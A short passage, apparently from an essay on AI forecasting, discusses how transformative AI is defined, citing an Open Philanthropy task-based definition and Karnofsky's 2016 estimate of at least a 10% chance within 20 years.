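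Some forecasters have avoided the historical comparison. An Open Philanthropy report on how quickly AI might advance forecasts AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. People can test for that without deciding how large the Industrial Revolution was, but the test measures what AI can do rather than its effect on the world.

Karnofsky used the vague definition to explain the idea and the detailed one to make predictions. In May 2016, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. In May 2036, people will be able to test whether AI can do most of the jobs of 2016 at about the cost of human workers. If it can't, they will have to decide whether some technology that AI produced has caused a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Their answer could depend on whether they look at economic growth, at how people live or at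 who governs them.
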